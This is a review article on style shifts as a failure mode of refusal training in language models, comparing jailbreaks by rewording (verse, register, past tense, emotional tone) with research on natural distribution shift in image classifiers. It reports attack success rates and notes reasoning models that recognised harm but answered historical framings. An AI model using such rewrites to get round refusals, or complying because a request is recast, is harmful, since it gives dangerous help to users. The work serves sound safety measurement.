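# Changes of writing style as a failure mode of safety training in language models

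## Refusal training, jailbreaks and shifts in style

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in large collections of text. A model with only this training will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime, so developers train models further to decline such requests. Many current models decline nearly every harmful request written in plain, direct prose. They often decline less reliably when the same request is written in another style, such as a poem or the language of a newspaper or government office, even if nobody has adjusted the wording to defeat a particular model.

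Image classifiers, which label photographs, showed a similar weakness some years earlier. Researchers came to treat ordinary variation in photographs and deliberate tampering as separate problems with different remedies. Refusal in language models may not follow the same pattern.

### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, using example answers, human or AI feedback, or both. It comes late in a model's development. Developers first pretrain the model on general text, which gives it its knowledge and its command of languages, dialects and literary forms, and then train it to follow instructions. Refusal training often has two steps. The model first learns to imitate example answers to harmful requests. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a person or another program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring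 kinds of answer more likely.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) gives the dataset sizes for its training recipe. For the first step, the researchers collected four worked answers to each of 1,000 requests from R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. For the second, they gathered 2,000 harmful requests, including 800 they found by probing their own model for weaknesses. Using those 800 is a form of adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to make the model fail. The researchers also mixed in harmless requests. A sample mix of 2,000 contains 600 harmful requests, 700 ordinary harmless ones, and 700 harmless ones that look suspicious. The last group guards against over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Without some such safeguard, a model could score perfectly on safety by refusing everything.

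OpenAI has since adopted the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, so that the model can give the safe part of an answer instead of a flat refusal. This method bases safety on the content of the answer rather than the apparent intent of the request. In principle, the wording of a request should then matter less, since a dangerous answer is equally dangerous however the question is phrased. But the model still learns from a finite set of requests, and only testing can show how well the training generalises to requests unlike them.

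### How researchers measure refusal

A refusal test puts a set of harmful requests to a model and labels each answer as safe or unsafe. The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get an answer judged unsafe:

ASR = unsafe answers ÷ harmful requests put to the model

Lower is safer. Despite the name, researchers also report an ASR for requests with no trick in them at all, as a baseline.

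*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is a typical test of this kind, with 440 requests, ten on each of 44 topics. An answer counts as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even when it opens with an apology or a warning. An answer that begins agreeably but offers nothing useful counts as a refusal.

Few groups can read thousands of answers by hand, so most use a judge model, a language model that labels answers as safe or unsafe. Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 human labels and trained small judges on part of them. The judge they chose agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

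Judges do worse on the answers that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. The finding therefore concerns doubtful answers, but whether an attack appears to work depends on how those answers are judged.

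The style of an answer can also mislead a judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a model to rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as stories. Human labels stayed the same, but the share of harmful answers that one widely used judge missed rose from 12% to 36%. The increase was only 12 answers, and another judge, LLaMA Guard 3, missed no more than before. But a request in verse may well draw an answer in verse, and then the judge, like the model, has to process unfamiliar text.

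Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, worked out the effect of such errors. Let *a* be the true share of unsafe answers, *t* the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The expected ASR is then

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the average measured ASRs are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two. The same arithmetic applies to one model tested in two styles, so some of a measured gap between prose and verse could come from the judge.

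Developers usually report the share of safe answers, which is the complement of the ASR, alongside the over-refusal rate. Anthropic tests both across 16 policy areas and seven languages. In September 2026, its Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests without the company's standing instructions and to 99.53% with them. The over-refusal rate was 0% without the instructions and 0.34% with them.

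### Style, register and genre

Test sets tend to vary the topic of a request much more than its wording. Xie and colleagues note that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests from 2023 that later tests often draw on, consists entirely of commands. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench requests had a near-identical partner at a strict similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. HarmBench, another common test, had 16% duplicates at the looser threshold. Golchin and Wetter also found that both AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on openly incriminating words, which people hiding a harmful purpose have reason to avoid.

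People write in far more ways than that. Suppose a cook wants to know how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft. As a text message the question might be "hey how long for a soft egg?? waters boiling already". In a formal letter it could read: "I should be grateful if you would advise me how long an egg ought to remain in boiling water for its yolk to stay soft." In verse it might go:

"The egg is in, the bubbles rise: / how long until the white will set / and leave the yolk, my breakfast's prize, / as soft as yolks can get?"

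The same answer serves all three, but they differ in style, which covers word choice, sentence structure, tense, tone and layout, as distinct from what the writer asks. A register is the variety of a language that suits a situation, such as news prose, official correspondence or chat. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the difference between a news article and a text message to a friend. A genre is a recognised kind of text with its own conventions, such as a poem, a news report or a screenplay. The terms overlap, since a news report is a genre that comes with a register. Some changes of style, such as moving a question from the present tense to the past, alter neither register nor genre.

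Changing the style of a request without changing the request itself is hard, because style can also suggest why someone is writing. The letter about the egg suggests that the writer has some official purpose, and the verse suggests play. A model may respond to these cues as well as to the wording.

The coverage gap is the difference between the requests in the safety training data and the requests people can and do write. Islam and colleagues searched 80,587 requests in twelve public English safety datasets for terms for harms specific to Bengali-speaking society, and found one occurrence. Word searches make it easy to count missing words, but they cannot detect a missing register.

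### Optimised attacks, constructed shifts and natural shifts

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its refusal training was meant to prevent. Such inputs come about in three ways:

- An optimised attack is an input found by searching for wording that makes a particular model fail, using its gradients (figures showing how a small change in the input would alter the output), its scores or its answers. One well-known method adds a string of characters to a request and changes them step by step to make an agreeable answer more likely. Another has a second model revise the request in the light of each reply.
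- A constructed style shift comes from rewriting existing test requests by a fixed rule, usually with another language model, and without feedback from the model under test.
- A natural shift arises because people really write that way, and not because a researcher rewrote the text.

Most published tests of style use requests rewritten for the test. In the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), Galisai, Cifani and colleagues took harmful requests from an existing test, had one model rewrite them in several literary and scholarly styles, and sent the results to 31 models. Xie and colleagues likewise reworded their 440 requests in 20 ways, from slang and misspellings to translation and ciphers. Rewriting gives researchers good control because they can compare a model's answers to the original and rewritten versions of each request. But verse or bureaucratic prose written by a model may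 differ from what people write, and rewriting can make the request less clear or add hints to it.

Real traffic, by contrast, contains requests as people wrote them. Before releasing GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI took de-identified conversations broadly representative of recent use, had the new model regenerate the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. But the style of real requests varies together with their topic and purpose, so a difference in the rate of unsafe answers cannot easily be attributed to style. The Bengali test of Islam and colleagues falls between the two approaches. It uses registers that Bangladeshis use every day, but a language model generated 570 of its 879 requests, which native speakers then reviewed.

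The distinction between optimised and constructed inputs is also slightly blurred. A researcher who tries many rewriting rules and keeps those that work has used feedback from models to choose the rules, but not to tune each request.

None of these labels describes the sender's intent. A person who writes in verse or bureaucratic language to get harmful help is still using a natural style, and a security team may run an optimised attack for good reasons.

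### Two proposed causes

The standard account of why jailbreaks work comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They proposed two causes.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can make these aims conflict. If harmless-looking instructions about the answer leave little room for a refusal in its usual wording, following them pulls the model away from refusing. In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, reversing such instructions removed the effect, as this explanation predicts.

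The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' clearest case used encoded text. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read it, and so gave essentially no harmful answers. GPT-4 could read it, and complied with about a third of the requests in one version of the test. They concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, since safety training would have to cover each new ability.

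Changing only the style of a request would engage mismatched generalisation. Pretraining data contain plenty of verse, news and official letters, so the model can process the request, but its refusal examples may include few such texts. Competing objectives also apply when the request constrains the answer. Wei and colleagues place instructions about the answer's style in this category, so a question in verse engages mismatched generalisation, while a demand for an answer in verse engages competing objectives. Many constructed tests combine the two. Galisai and colleagues designed theirs to do so by attaching an interpretation task to each rewritten text, so a high ASR on such a test cannot be attributed to style alone.

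Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the commercial models and describe their confirmation of this account as indirect. The account also risks being circular. If the only sign that a style lay outside the safety training is that the model failed on it, the explanation just restates the failure. Researchers can avoid this only if they can see or control the training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a "prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood. Researchers continue to use the scheme nonetheless. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for instance, attributes mismatched generalisation to the small amount of safety data and to overfitting, which means learning the patterns of the training examples too closely.

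### Average case and worst case

Suppose a researcher puts ten harmful requests to a model in four styles: plain prose, chat, a formal letter and verse. The model refuses all ten in plain prose, but it gives an unsafe answer to request 3 in chat, to request 7 as a letter, and to requests 3 and 9 in verse. Four of the 40 answers are unsafe, so the average-case attack success rate (ASR) for this mix of styles is 10%. The worst-case ASR is 30%, because a persistent person who tries all four styles can get an unsafe answer to three of the ten requests.

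The gap grows quickly with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a jailbreak with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Wei and colleagues found a similar increase from trying different methods. Half of the 30 variants they tried on GPT-4, including controls, worked on fewer than a quarter of 32 harmful requests, but for each request, at least one of 28 attacks worked.

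Developers now measure both average and worst-case safety. OpenAI's estimate from real traffic for GPT-5.5 is an average. One of the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the worst case. An automated attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The card also reports results on deliberately difficult conversations from real use, but OpenAI warns that those error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. An average always depends on the mix of requests behind it, and so does effective robustness, which measures how much better a model does under a shift than its performance on ordinary test data would predict.

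Confusing an attack success rate (ASR) based on single attempts with one based on the best of many can reverse a conclusion. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method's score used the most harmful of 392 answers to each request, while the older method's used a single answer. For the same reason, the ASR from a style test that sends each rewritten request once is not comparable with the ASR of an optimised attack that keeps the best of several hundred tries.

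## What image classifiers showed about natural shifts

Effective robustness comes from research on image classifiers. Much of that research used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, such as payphone and rocking chair. Researchers train a model on these photographs, then measure its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly, on a separate test set from the same source. By 2020 the best models scored above 85%, but they were less accurate on photographs that someone else had collected.

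*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined which of 204 existing models lost the least accuracy under 213 test conditions. The models date from 2012 to 2020 and are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the paper's method of measurement.

### New photographs and altered photographs

Taori and colleagues called a shift natural if the test contained only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone had altered existing images to test robustness. They used seven natural tests:

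- ImageNetV2, for which researchers repeated the original collection process as closely as they could.
- ObjectNet, which has everyday objects against varied backgrounds and from varied angles.
- Two sets of single frames from videos.
- Two tests of consistency between neighbouring frames of the same videos.
- ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one particular model, ResNet-50, had labelled wrongly.

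The synthetic tests included 38 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and simulated fog, and a version of the ImageNet test set in altered artistic styles. They also included adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes computed to make a particular model fail. Adversarial examples correspond to optimised attacks on language models.

Most earlier work on robustness relied on altered images because images are easy to alter precisely. But the images a classifier receives in use mostly differ in scene, objects and lighting, and it was unclear whether progress on altered images carried over to these natural differences. A style shift constructed by altering text is likewise synthetic.

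### Effective and relative robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on a shifted test as well, so higher accuracy under a shift does not by itself show that a model copes better with the shift. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues first took 78 standard models, which had learned only from the usual ImageNet training set and without any technique meant to improve robustness. They plotted each model's accuracy on the ordinary test against its accuracy on the shifted test and fitted a line. Effective robustness is a model's distance above that line:

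ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β is the accuracy under the shift that the line predicts. The line is straight on a logit scale, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

logit(β(*x*)) = *a* × logit(*x*) + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* are fitted to the standard models. The logit scale stretches the two ends of the range, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best fits.

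Relative robustness compares a model *f*′, which has had some robustness technique applied to it, with the same model *f* without the technique:

τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*)

Suppose that, for a hypothetical shift, the line represents a fall in the odds of a correct answer to a third. Model A is a standard model with 75% accuracy on the ordinary test. Its odds of 3 to 1 fall to 1 to 1 under the shift, which is 50% accuracy. Models B and C are versions of A with different techniques applied.

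| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Accuracy the line predicts | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0 | – |
| B | 90% | 75% | 75% | 0 | +25 points |
| C | 60% | 40% | 33.3% | +6.7 points | −10 points |

Model B gains 25 points under the shift but has no effective robustness, because any standard model with 90% ordinary accuracy would do as well. Comparing the drops in accuracy would also be misleading, since B drops only 15 points and A drops 25. Model C does better under the shift than expected from its low ordinary accuracy, but it still labels fewer images correctly there than A does. Taori and colleagues therefore required a useful technique to score above zero on both measures.

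### How the models did

The models were less accurate on new photographs, but their ordinary accuracy predicted their accuracy under the shift very well. The *r*² of the fitted line, which is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for the two sets of video frames.

The testbed included 86 models with some robustness technique, such as adversarial training or altered training images. Few of them rose clearly above the line on new photographs. In one version of ResNet-50, adversarial training raised average accuracy under attack from 21% to about 60% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 62.4%. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 only moved from −0.8 to +0.5 points. Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to attacks and 0.24 with robustness to corruptions.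 The test in altered artistic styles also predicted effective robustness poorly, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.44 across the seven natural tests.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports a similar result for methods that train a model on several kinds of image so that it can handle a new kind. The paper compares nine algorithms on seven datasets and finds that ordinary training, done carefully, matches the best specialised methods.

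Adversarial training did better on the two tests of neighbouring video frames. A model had to label a frame and up to 20 similar frames around it correctly, so a single mistake counted as a failure. This measures worst-case performance on natural images, under changes that resemble the small ones adversarial training prepares a model for. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test and 4.9 on the other. But among the ResNet-50 versions, their average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Like model C in the example, they did better on these tests than their ordinary accuracy would predict, but worse than the models without adversarial training.

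The results for changes of style are a stronger exception. Taori and colleagues analysed ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, separately from their seven main tests. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on it and a relative robustness of 5.7 points, so it met both requirements. A technique that trains on heavily altered images reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The usual summary, that adversarial training does little for natural shifts, therefore fits new photographs of objects much better than artistic renditions.

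Even when adversarial training works, its effectiveness can depend on superficial properties of the data. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered two image collections while keeping the content recognisable, and trained new models on each version. Ordinary accuracy stayed about the same, but robustness to attack changed a great deal. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a training method with a mathematical guarantee had an error rate under attack of 37.7% on the original images and 3.0% on versions with every pixel rounded to black or white.

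Plotted against ordinary accuracy, accuracy on ImageNet-A follows a bent line, because its makers chose images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while above that level each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A test built from one model's mistakes is especially hard for that model and its weaker predecessors, but may soon be much easier for newer models.

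More training data gave the most consistent benefit, although it was small for new photographs. The testbed had 30 models trained on substantially more data than the rest. On ImageNetV2, the best of these had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and a group trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5, but another model trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. On ImageNet-R, gains reached 29.1 points but also varied between models.

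The amount of data alone did not explain the benefit. Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as 1/32, and on subsets of its categories. Training on less data lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. Adding examples of the same kind moved a model along the line, so only a different kind of data could move it above the line.

### Where the line held and where it broke

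Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely the pattern applied, using more than 3,000 trained models. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, the *R*² was 0.997 for a newly collected test set. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region. Old methods such as nearest-neighbour matching lay on the same line as modern neural networks, as did half-trained networks and networks trained on as little as 1% of the data.

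Accuracy did not follow the line for slides of breast tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Much of the difference between hospitals was in how they stained and scanned the same kind of tissue. So models that score equally well on the ordinary test can differ widely in accuracy after even a natural change in appearance.

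Some synthetic shifts fit a line closely and others did not. Simulated fog had an *R*² of 0.990. Random noise applied independently to each pixel had an *R*² of only 0.44, but this rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlation between pixels as real images. Whether a person or a program made the shift therefore did not determine whether performance was predictable.

They also proposed a simple mathematical model of why a line should appear. Two classes of data form round clouds in a space of *d* dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and displaces their centres along a random direction. For a classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with high probability,

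Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

where Φ⁻¹, the probit function, stretches the scale much as the logit does. The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one direction that a given classifier relies on, so the displacement hardly affects any classifier and all of them stay close to the line.

The argument fails if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the displacement. The adversary can then target one model's weakness, so two models with equal ordinary accuracy can have very different accuracy on the shifted data. This gives a reason to expect optimised attacks to behave differently from unoptimised shifts, although the proof covers only linear classifiers and idealised data. However, the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on the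 benchmark OODRobustBench, robustness to attacks fell considerably when the data shifted, but the remaining robustness was a linear function of the original robustness.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, that noisy training data with many nuisance features (features irrelevant to the right answer) can make ordinary accuracy and accuracy under a shift negatively correlated. A model can then improve its ordinary accuracy by relying on features that cause errors once the data change.

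### CLIP and the role of training data

In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a family of models trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Most ImageNet models lost 12 points on ImageNetV2, but CLIP models lost only 6 and also did unusually well on sketches, artistic renditions and ObjectNet. No earlier technique had produced such a large gain in effective robustness across so many natural shifts.

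CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, its composition, the use of text in training, the use of text when labelling images, and the training objective, which teaches a model to match related items and tell unrelated ones apart. The experiments on fractions of ImageNet had already given evidence against size.

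To test the effect of text, the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They then trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with category labels. The two models showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted images, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models. Training with text therefore made little difference to robustness when the images were the same.

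A second experiment used different training images and largely removed the text. Fang and colleagues started with a model that had learned from nearly 15 million Flickr images without captions. They then trained it to classify about 1.7 million of those images, using labels they got by searching the captions for category names. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet, while a CLIP model trained on the full set with captions scored 37.9%. The two had similar effective robustness. Neither changing the wording of the category descriptions nor using CLIP's type of training objective on ImageNet alone explained the robustness gain.

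The remaining explanation was the composition of the training set. Fang and colleagues attributed the effect to its greater diversity, but they compared whole collections and did not vary diversity separately. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a more direct test, in which a very large web collection was sorted into photographs and renditions and CLIP models were trained on different mixtures of the two. Models trained on only one kind performed about as poorly on the other as models trained on ImageNet. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle a new style thus depended on that style being in its training data.

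Pretraining on broad data still helps, but the gain varies by dataset. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports averages for four types of image model with and without pretraining. Pretraining raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 80.7% on datasets with controlled shifts, but only from 51.0% to 67.0% on real-world datasets.

Training a broadly pretrained model further on a narrow task can undo some of the benefit of the broad pretraining. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during this further training, even as ordinary accuracy rose.

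### The same measurements in language tasks

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) made similar measurements on text in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They started from SQuAD, a test in which a model reads a passage from Wikipedia and picks out the words that answer a question, and built new test sets from Wikipedia, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They collected questions and answers the same way each time, so the test sets differed mainly in the source of the passages. Newspaper articles, forum posts and customer reviews differ in register, but also in topic.

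More than 100 models were tested and scored by F1, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, scores were 3.8 points lower on the newspaper articles than on the original test, 14.0 points lower on Reddit and 17.4 points lower on Amazon. For each new test, the relationship between models' original and new scores was close to linear, with *R*² values of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.89. Human scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the models' drops were not simply due to harder passages. Differences in the types of answer, the sentence structure and the reasoning required also could not account for most of the drop.

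Extra training data had mixed effects here as well. Among models trained on five additional question-answering datasets, the best scored well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, while many of the others gained little or nothing.

A wider comparison found a less regular relationship. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets covering five language tasks. For each task, they trained models on one dataset and tested them on that dataset and on three others chosen to be different and difficult. Most often, performance on the other datasets rose in a straight line as performance on the first improved. In question answering, the line had a bend, and performance on the other datasets rose slowly at first and faster later. In natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from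 another, performance on the other datasets mostly fell before it rose.

In one pair of datasets for detecting toxic comments, the better a model did on ordinary comments, the worse it did on the shifted set. Yuan and colleagues had made that set by altering comments repeatedly until they fooled a model. They suggest that the models had learned superficial cues to toxicity, which the alterations removed.

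They also tried five techniques meant to improve robustness. The most effective was FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that makes small changes to the numerical representation of a text. It raised the score on the altered toxic comments from 57.5 to 63.6. The other two shifted sets for the same task contained implicit hate speech and machine-written text about minorities, and FreeLB lowered the scores on them by 1.6 and 0.9 points. These losses are small enough to be due to chance, but the score rose only on the set where the shift was adversarial. No technique helped consistently across all the datasets of a task.

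Some older tests have since become too easy to reveal a gap. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) covers 19 models and finds that on several pairs of datasets, the best model scored above 90% on the original test and about as well on the shifted one. On other pairs, even the best model lost about 25 points, and in reading comprehension no model scored above 90% without a drop on the shifted test.

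Large language models complicate the comparison because their training data isn't limited to one of these datasets. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, given no examples, scored 85.6% on Amazon reviews, below the 90.9% of a smaller model trained on such reviews. On a set of sentences collected to fool earlier models, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.5% and the smaller model 47.4%. This apparent large gain in effective robustness may not show that GPT-3.5 Turbo handles shifts better, because its pretraining data may have contained text much like the second test, or even the test itself.

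Leaked questions can also inflate the ordinary score and make a drop look larger than it is. *ThinkBench* (2025) compares language models' results on published reasoning problems with their results on new variants. For most models, the gap was much smaller on the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on a set of older ones, and the researchers concluded that the older questions had leaked into training data.

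A recent example closer to AI safety involves detectors of malicious prompts, which screen the inputs to a language model. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one detector ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.7% of the time on held-out prompts from the datasets it had learned from. When the researchers held out entire datasets, the figure fell to 91.2%. Both scores could seem good, but wrong rankings were about 29 times as common in the second test.

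### What the finding relied on

The regular lines in image classification depended on four conditions.

**A fixed task.** The categories meant the same thing on both tests, and Taori and colleagues compared accuracy only on categories the tests shared. One video set's categories matched ImageNet's poorly, which may be why its fit was the loosest of the four. People did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which suggests that the drop in accuracy came from the models rather than from harder-to-recognise pictures.

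People had thoroughly reviewed the labels in the natural test sets. This matters because if labels are wrong more often on one test than on the other, the errors look like an effect of the shift. One way to estimate accuracy without labels is to measure how often pairs of models give the same answer. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) finds that this agreement can follow a line much as accuracy does. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a method based on agreement had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with true accuracy on two shifted sets. However, agreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share.

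The 78 standard models all did the same task, and their ordinary accuracy ranged from 57% for AlexNet, released in 2012, to more than 83%. A line fitted to only a few models, or to many models with nearly identical scores, would be a poor basis for predicting how another model would perform. Mixing different kinds of model can also hide the pattern. For photographs from wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found one line for models pretrained on ImageNet and another for models trained from scratch.

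Effective robustness is measured against a line fitted to a reference group of models. This group should exclude models that already had the technique under test, because they would shift the line towards themselves. Other ways of measuring robustness also need a reference. A weak model's performance may drop only slightly under a shift because it was already poor, so *ControlledShifts* (2026), which studies predicting the movements of road users, compares each model with a very simple predictor and with a copy of itself trained without the shift. A reference group is harder to find for refusal, since nearly every chat model has had refusal training and few developers publish the data they used for it.

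## A change of tense and a change of tone

The simplest constructed style shifts change only one feature of a request. One large study put requests into the past tense, and another gave them an emotional tone such as fear or flattery. Both reported large rises in the attack success rate (ASR), but both gave each request several chances to succeed, so some of the rise may come from the repeated attempts rather than the tense or tone.

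### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each request as a question about the past. The same change might turn "How long should I boil an egg?" into "How long did people boil eggs?" They tried up to 20 different rewrites of each request on the model under test, and counted the attack on that request as a success if any of them drew an unsafe answer.

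Three judges labelled the answers: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and a simple set of rules. The two language models compared each answer with the original request, so a purely historical answer should not have counted as unsafe. The table gives the ASR according to GPT-4, except in the last column.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense, up to 20 rewrites | Future tense, up to 20 rewrites | Past tense, Llama 3 70B as judge |
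|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% | 50% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% | 50% |

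GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1% of the direct requests and to 57% of the requests after one past-tense rewrite of each. Twenty rewrites of each request raised the share to 88%, and for many models the share began to level off after about ten. Andriushchenko and Flammarion do not state how many times they sent each direct request.

For most models, the attack worked on nearly all requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It worked less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain words that mark them as harmful in any tense. It also sometimes failed on very specific requests, such as one for a poem about a particular event.

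Rewriting a request in the past tense also turns a command into a question and makes the writer seem curious about history. The future-tense test helps to separate the effects of these changes because it used the same rewriting model and the same number of tries. On GPT-4o the future tense reached 61%, so only 27 of the 87 points are specific to the past tense. The rest comes from whatever the two kinds of rewrite have in common. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet the future tense reached only 5%, so almost the whole effect there depended on the past tense.

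Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for the difference, neither of which they tested directly. Refusal training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about the past as more innocent. The reasoning summaries from o1-preview and o1-mini give some support to the second explanation. In successful attacks, the summaries often included an acknowledgment that the request might be harmful, but the model answered because the question was historical.

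### What repeated tries add

The formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, assumes that every try has the same independent chance of success. With GPT-4o's single-rewrite rate of 57%, it gives a success rate of 92% after three tries (1 − 0.43³) and almost 100% after 20. The actual rate after 20 tries was 88%. The formula gives too high a result because some requests draw an unsafe answer on almost any try and others almost never do. If the first try fails, the request is probably one of the harder ones, so the second try has less than a 57% chance of success.

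Three hypothetical sets of requests show how much this matters. In each set, a single try succeeds 10% of the time on average.

| Chance of success on each try | ASR after 1 try | ASR after 5 tries | ASR after 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every request | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 19% for half the requests, 1% for the other half | 10% | 35% | 58% |
| 100% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

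Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of this spread in two Llama 2 chat models. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 plain requests at many randomness settings. The ASR for a single answer stayed near 20% at almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer among the 49 rose as randomness increased. More requests had moved from almost no chance of an unsafe answer to a small chance, which is often enough to produce one in 49 tries.

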